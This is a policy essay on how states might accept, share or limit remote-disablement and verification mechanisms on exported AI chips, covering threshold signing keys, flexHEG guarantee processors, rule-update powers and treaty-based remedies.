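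The arguments in all three countries were about supply, cost and who could do business with whom, and privacy hardly came up. This may be partly because many of the data centres serve commercial customers, often foreign ones, so an inspector would see little that belonged to the host government. A demand to inspect a defence ministry's own cluster would be a harder test, but the rule was not aimed at such clusters.

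The South-East Asian governments feared losing future chip shipments. Nobody was proposing to put an off-switch in their chips either. Their reaction is good evidence that they care about dependence on American supply, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a mechanism that could stop the chips they already have.

### Whether checks can replace export controls

Supporters of chip verification argue that it would give Washington less reason to refuse sales to whole countries. If they are right, a host state that dislikes being observed might still accept some observation to make its chip supply more secure.

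The UAE is the best case for this argument, because its licensing exemption came after it had accepted American monitoring. But its investments in the United States or its weaker ties with China might have persuaded Washington instead, so the exemption does not show what verification alone would have achieved.

The November rule is evidence against the argument, at least for now. A company qualifies for the exclusion by having an American headquarters or parent. A Thai company could pass every location check and disclose all its customers, and it would still need a licence that its American competitor could avoid. Singapore's offer of checks has so far brought praise, further talks and a possible role in writing a standard, though two weeks is too short to call the offer a failure. It would be a clear success if a company from one of the five countries won an exemption by agreeing to verification.

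Critics of such deals have a different objection, which is that acceptance may only show how little choice a country has. Suppose a steady supply of American chips is worth *V* to a host state, and its best alternative is worth *A*. Accepting checks raises the probability of getting the American chips from *p*₀ to *p*₁, but being monitored costs the state *M* in lost secrecy and independence. It should accept if

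(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × (*V* − *A*) > *M*.

A hypothetical state values American chips at $10 billion and puts the cost of monitoring at the equivalent of $1 billion. If accepting checks raises the probability of supply from 50 to 90 per cent and the best alternative is worth $2 billion, the expected gain before subtracting the cost of monitoring is $3.2 billion, so the state should agree. If Huawei or a European company could offer an alternative worth $8 billion, the gain would fall to $0.8 billion, which is less than the cost of monitoring, and the state should refuse even though it dislikes monitoring no more than before.

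A state's agreement to accept checks shows only that it objects to them less than it wants the chips. A country with no other source of advanced chips would accept almost anything, so its agreement reveals little about how strongly it objects. It might also withdraw its consent as soon as a good alternative came on the market, which makes that consent a risky basis for a lasting verification system.

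Weak bargaining power is only part of the explanation. A government that strongly objected to being observed but had no choice would probably delay and offer the minimum. Singapore volunteered checks the day after the announcement, and Malaysia asked for more information about chips on its territory so that it could keep a registry. Wong was not simply deferring to Washington, having called American claims about excess capacity in Singapore "misguided and wrong", as The Straits Times reported. The more likely explanation is that *M* is small for commercial data centres and both governments knew it.

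Refusals by a country in a weak position are more informative, because it risks more by refusing. The clearest example here is Malaysia's refusal to exclude Chinese investors. Anwar was protecting the value of dealing with somebody other than the United States, which is *A* in the inequality. Earlier, American allies and partners had joined companies in protesting against the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so governments have some experience of successfully resisting limits on supply.

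The table sets out the positions of the main buyers.

| Buyer | Main complaint | Remedy sought | Terms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Foreign legal access and dependence on foreign technology | Minimum sovereignty levels, with most of the score for independence | Some remaining dependence, if a supplier meets every minimum |
| UAE | Bargaining centred on uncertain supply | Large, regular deliveries with fewer licences | American operators, customer checks, reporting, investment in the US and weaker ties with China |
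| Saudi Arabia | Bargaining centred on access to chips | Approval for Humain's purchases | Security and reporting requirements |
| Singapore | Risk to legitimate companies' supply, and too little American help with investigations | "Trusted access" to American technology | Help with US checks on how companies use chips |
| Malaysia | Unclear rules, missing import records and possible limits on Chinese investors | A list of importers and freedom to deal with other countries | Compliance by data centres and a ban on business with Megaspeed |

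## Who should control a switch

Governments in the Gulf and South-East Asia have bargained over future supplies of chips, but nobody has yet asked them to buy chips that a foreign government could disable. If Washington did ask, for example under the stricter bill that Foster plans, an obvious compromise would be for several governments to share control of the switch. The protection this gave a host state would depend on how many signatures a chip requires and who can change that number.

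### How many governments can stop a chip

Suppose a chip stops unless it regularly receives a fresh licence, and *n* governments hold signing keys. The chip accepts a licence that carries at least *k* signatures. If *r* governments refuse to sign, *n* − *r* signatures remain available, so the chip stops when

*n* − *r* < *k*, which means *r* ≥ *n* − *k* + 1.

If a chip needs signatures from three of five governments to keep running, two refusals leave it running and a third stops it. When *k* of *n* signatures are required, blocking therefore takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) treats *n* − *k* as enough, which is one too few.

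A chip could instead run until *k* of the *n* governments order it to stop. A host state would prefer this, because a broken cable or an undecided government could not shut the chip down. But the operator could block the order, so Petrie and colleagues also rely on expiring licences. Designers can still choose how many governments must refuse renewal to stop the chip deliberately. To require four of five, they set the number needed to renew the licence at 5 − 4 + 1 = 2.

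The last column of the table assumes that each government accidentally misses 1 per cent of renewals, independently of the others.

| Licence rule | Signatures that keep the chip running | Refusals that stop it | Chance that accidents alone block a renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals must both sign | 2 | 1 | About 1 in 50 |
| Either of two rivals may sign | 1 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three of five must sign | 3 | 3 | About 1 in 100,000 |
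| Two of five must sign | 2 | 4 | About 1 in 20 million |

With *n* signatories, the number of signatures needed to keep a chip running and the number of refusals needed to stop it always add up to *n* + 1. Requiring more refusals therefore lets fewer signatories keep the chip running when most want it stopped. If a host state asks for a lower signature threshold to make chips harder to stop, a thief will also need fewer stolen keys to defeat the system. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate so that one stolen key is not enough, but leaves open who those parties should be.

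If the United States and China both had to sign, either could stop every chip by refusing, and a host such as the UAE would be exposed to two foreign governments instead of one. Aarne and Petrie see this arrangement as a useful source of leverage between the rivals themselves. Each bloc could disable much of the other's computing power, and the one falling behind could use that threat to negotiate a slowdown or a share of the technology.

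If a signature from either the United States or China were enough to keep a chip running, the chip would stop only if both refused to sign. The host could then rely on whichever country it had better relations with at the time. But the United States could no longer stop any chip that China wanted to keep running, including chips smuggled to China.

A three-of-five rule offers little protection if the signatories are not independent. A vendor state with two dependable allies among the five already has the three refusals it needs. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand individual vetoes over changes to the rules, partly because they fear such coalitions, and suggest that smaller states could share one vote as a bloc. Singapore and Malaysia might then have to agree with each other before they could cast a vote.

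Shared signing is well understood. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) defines "unilateral-signing resistance", which requires that nobody ever holds enough secret material to authorise something alone, even during setup. A host state should insist on this, because otherwise Nvidia could generate all the keys, keep copies and sign without the other signatories. But a system that requires two rivals to sign can meet this definition and still let either one stop every chip by refusing.

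### The host's veto

Suppose the host state is one of the *n* signatories. If *k* = 1, it can sign its own licences indefinitely and nobody else can stop its chips. If *k* is 2 or more, the other governments can stop them by all refusing to sign. Any threshold that lets the others constrain the host therefore also lets them stop its chips against its will, which is what the host objects to.

The choice of threshold can still make coercion much harder. With five signatories and a threshold of two, the host needs only one other signature to keep its chips running, so they stop only if all four other governments refuse to sign. Washington could not use such a switch to win a trade concession unless the other three joined in. The switch would still work in an emergency that alarmed all four. The drawback for Washington is that the host and one ally could keep the chips running through anything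 less serious.

A switch that the host can veto is also useful against thieves. Suppose the United States and the UAE each hold a key, a licence signed by either is valid, and every licence names a particular chip. The UAE can then keep its ministries' chips running even if Washington objects. If somebody steals 500 of them, both governments can refuse to license those 500. This would address much of the smuggling that American lawmakers cite as their reason for tracking chips, without letting Washington threaten the ministries.

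A system in which either side's signature was enough to license a chip would fail if the host government were helping the smugglers. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government reports chips as lost and secretly moves them to a hidden data centre. A government that had really lost the chips would give up nothing by agreeing that nobody may license them, but a dishonest one could go on licensing the hidden chips in secret. The two sides would need a way to prove which licences they had not issued, which Petrie and colleagues consider harder than proving that a licence exists.

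### When a state might accept a switch it cannot veto

A state may be more willing to accept such a switch if it binds a rival equally. Aarne and Petrie model two major powers that have agreed to limit AI development. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. *W* is the value of winning an AI race, *d* the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and *p* the chance that the first to break the agreement wins. Breaking it does not pay if

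*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a state would need a 74 per cent chance of winning for breaking the agreement to make sense. If winning is worth 2, the figure drops to 56 per cent. The conclusion is therefore sensitive to values that nobody can measure, but it explains why a government might give up some control over its own chips in return for limits on its rival's.

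The model fits the United States and China much better than the UAE or Malaysia, which have little prospect of winning such a race. For them, equal treatment would mean requiring the same signatures for data centres in Virginia as for those in Abu Dhabi. Even then, the vendor state could leave gradually by producing new chips without the mechanism, an option that Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is open to any state able to make its own chips. A host state that imports all its advanced chips would not have that option.

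Rules that apply equally to every country can also have unequal effects. A majority could approve a rule that slowed one type of chip or model everywhere, knowing that one country was its main user.

### Rules inside a sealed box

Petrie and colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which would replace many case-by-case decisions with rules that the hardware applies by itself. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a "guarantee processor", a small computer between the chip and the outside world. If anybody tried to open the enclosure, a detection system would wipe the secret keys and could also destroy the chip. The design would keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

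To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, the guarantee processors would work as follows:

1. Count. Each one counts the operations that its chip performs.
2. Attach. When the chip sends a result to another chip, the processor attaches a signed record of the work behind it.
3. Combine. The receiving processor merges this with its own record, listing each chip separately so that it does not count the same work twice.
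4. Report or block. The processor either certifies that the total is below the limit, or blocks any operation that would exceed it.

A flexHEG could certify a chip's approximate location, the data used in training or a model's results on a safety test, and could do so in a single statement with no supporting detail. The same processor could restrict what the chip does, for instance by requiring a licence for large training runs or preventing a model from leaving a group of approved machines. It could not judge intentions, since a search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user means to repair or exploit them.

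The design would be open to engineers from every country involved. To check that the factory had followed it, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000. If *c* devices contain a hidden switch, the chance of testing at least one of them is

1 − 0.999ᶜ.

If each device has a 0.1 per cent chance of being tested, the chance of testing at least one altered device is 63 per cent when 1,000 have been altered and more than 99.99 per cent when 10,000 have. Anyone who wanted to shut down a large cluster would have to alter many chips and would probably face detection, provided the examiners could recognise the switch. Spying is harder to catch this way because stealing a model might take only one compromised device.

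For blocs that will not trust a common design, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in each enclosure, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if the processors' outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly approve something the other's processor would reject. But either could stop the chip by making its own processor disagree, which has the same effect as requiring both rivals to sign.

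### Who may change the rules

A chip that applies fixed rules locally would give foreign governments very little leverage. But FlexHEG's designers want the rules to be changeable because AI technology moves quickly and early versions will contain mistakes. Petrie and colleagues say the power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

Each version of the rules could expire after, say, three months, to stop owners from keeping old ones. The chip would then lock or fall back to more restrictive rules. Even a chip that sends nothing abroad about its work would need new signatures four times a year, so the host would again depend on an expiring licence.

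In the basic version of Aarne and Petrie's proposal, every approving state has to sign new rules, but a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the existing ones. Without that option, a single state could threaten the whole system by refusing to sign. With three blocs and a majority rule, two blocs can still refuse an extension together and make demands of the third. Letting any one bloc grant an extension would prevent this, but a bloc could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

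A state that blocks an extension normally locks its own chips too, so it harms itself by carrying out the threat. It loses much less if it has found a way around the lock or owns plenty of chips without one. A vendor state is more likely than a host state to be in that position.

The power to change the signatories matters even more. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes updates that can change who approves later updates and how many votes they need. Suppose it takes four of five governments to stop a chip, but only three to approve a new list of signatories. Three governments could remove the other two and then stop the chips. The host's safety therefore depends on how hard it is to change the rules that protect it. Designers could prevent such changes by building the list permanently into the circuitry, as Petrie does with the off-switch's public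 key, but nobody could then replace a stolen key or admit a new member.

The original plan for flexHEGs included rules about what later updates could do, such as a ban on updates that made chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues now think such rules are probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Somebody would have to define "kill switch" precisely enough for firmware to recognise one, and the firmware that checked updates would have to be almost perfect from the start because nobody could update it.

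A guaranteed minimum might be easier to define. For example, small clusters could keep working whatever the signatories did. That could protect a ministry's everyday use of AI, though not a national champion's training runs. But *Technical Options* notes that a generous minimum would weaken the controls, while a very low one would be almost worthless. Nobody could force users to fix a security flaw in the guaranteed minimum.

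Aarne and Petrie also consider making updates voluntary. Owners would install only updates that gave them more freedom, so the rules could loosen over time but never tighten. This would suit a host state well, but the vendor state would have to get the rules right before it sold the chips, because it could not add a restriction later if a new danger appeared.

### What nobody has designed yet

Ansari considers a political objection the main obstacle to remote disablement, and the usual answer to it is to share authority over the switch among independent jurisdictions. But in April 2026 Ansari found that researchers had "not designed in detail" how that would work. Ansari rated the related idea of requiring several parties to approve a training run as speculative. It had no prototype, and nobody had settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories or what should happen when one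 failed to respond.

This is slightly unfair to Aarne and Petrie, who worked through expiry dates, extensions and vetoes a year earlier. But their scheme mainly covers changes to common rules and leaves the choice of signatories to negotiation, so a host government could not ask a vendor to price it.

Later work has improved some of the parts. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) combines ordinary signatures with a shared cryptographic seal, so a thief who has stolen the members' signing keys still cannot approve anything. Nobody has adapted this general method to AI chips, and it guards against false approval but not against refusal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys technical ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, but it explicitly excludes sovereignty problems and does not cover the institutions that would resolve disputes.

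*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses why states might accept controls in their chips. It argues that countries with export controls would gain a more precise tool than an embargo, and suggests starting with subsidised pilots in public services such as national health systems, where it expects the least political difficulty. But health systems would be one of the worst places to start for a host state worried about being cut off.

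### Remedies that need less agreement

Several weaker remedies would not require governments to run a switch together. The vendor state would give up something different in each case.

| Remedy | What the vendor state gives up | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Verification with no power to disable | Any means of stopping installed chips | Refuse new chips, updates and support |
| Long licences | A quick stop | Let the licences run out |
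| A signing key held by the host | Stopping chips without the host's consent | Refuse new chips, updates and support |
| Spare chips and parts held by the host | Some leverage from repairs, and some control over where spare chips go | Refuse to replenish the stock |
| Treaty limits on using a switch | The legal right to use it as a bargaining tool | Break the treaty, because the switch still works |

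Verification alone is the simplest answer to the fear of a switch, since the chips keep running even if the operator refuses a verification request. Aarne and Petrie think it could also make an agreement between rivals more stable, because if one side cheats, the other can respond immediately, whereas under enforced rules the honest side's chips would stay locked. But any punishment has to come from outside the chip, and one of their examples is blocking further chip sales. Petrie and colleagues argue that verification gives states no coercive power they did not already have, though the United States already has a great deal through its control of chip supply.

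Without a switch, the other side may also want to observe more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would pass the lower limit in about 42 minutes and the upper one in about three days, so the proposed coalition would have to find and monitor a great many chips. The coalition hopes to develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips that would reduce the number of inspections. A host state could therefore have to choose between more inspectors and on-chip controls, and easing its objection to either observation or disablement might make the other worse.

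Long licences give the host time to negotiate, but they also let owners delay safety fixes. *Technical Options* notes that if a device needs a new licence only every three months, its owner can ignore an update for that long.

Giving the host a signing key goes further, because the vendor state could no longer stop the chips on its own. The concession is much bigger if the same key also approves firmware. The host could then write its own security patches during a dispute, but it could also approve firmware that removed every restriction on the chips.

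A stock of spare chips would protect the host as installed chips gradually fail, but the vendor state would worry that the operator might switch the spares on immediately or sell them. The host also cannot stockpile patches for flaws that nobody has discovered.

A treaty could allow a shutdown only after an independent panel had found, for example, that somebody had stolen the chips or was using them for a banned training run. It could also require notice and set an end date. Sastry and colleagues recommend writing such limits into law, covering the controls officials may use and the procedures they must follow. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for AI treaties, is of limited help here because, as Ansari points out, it works with the consent of its members and has no power to disable a nuclear plant remotely.

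Legal limits may also take effect too late. In June 2026, Anthropic obeyed the US government's order before disputing it, and a company holding the key to a foreign government's chips might do the same.

The panel's decision would have more effect if the panel had its own signing key. If a licence needed a signature from either the vendor state or the panel, the chips would keep running unless both refused to sign. The vendor state would give up the power to disable the chips alone, and the host would give up its veto. Both states would need to trust the panel more than they trusted each other, and they would first have to agree on its members.
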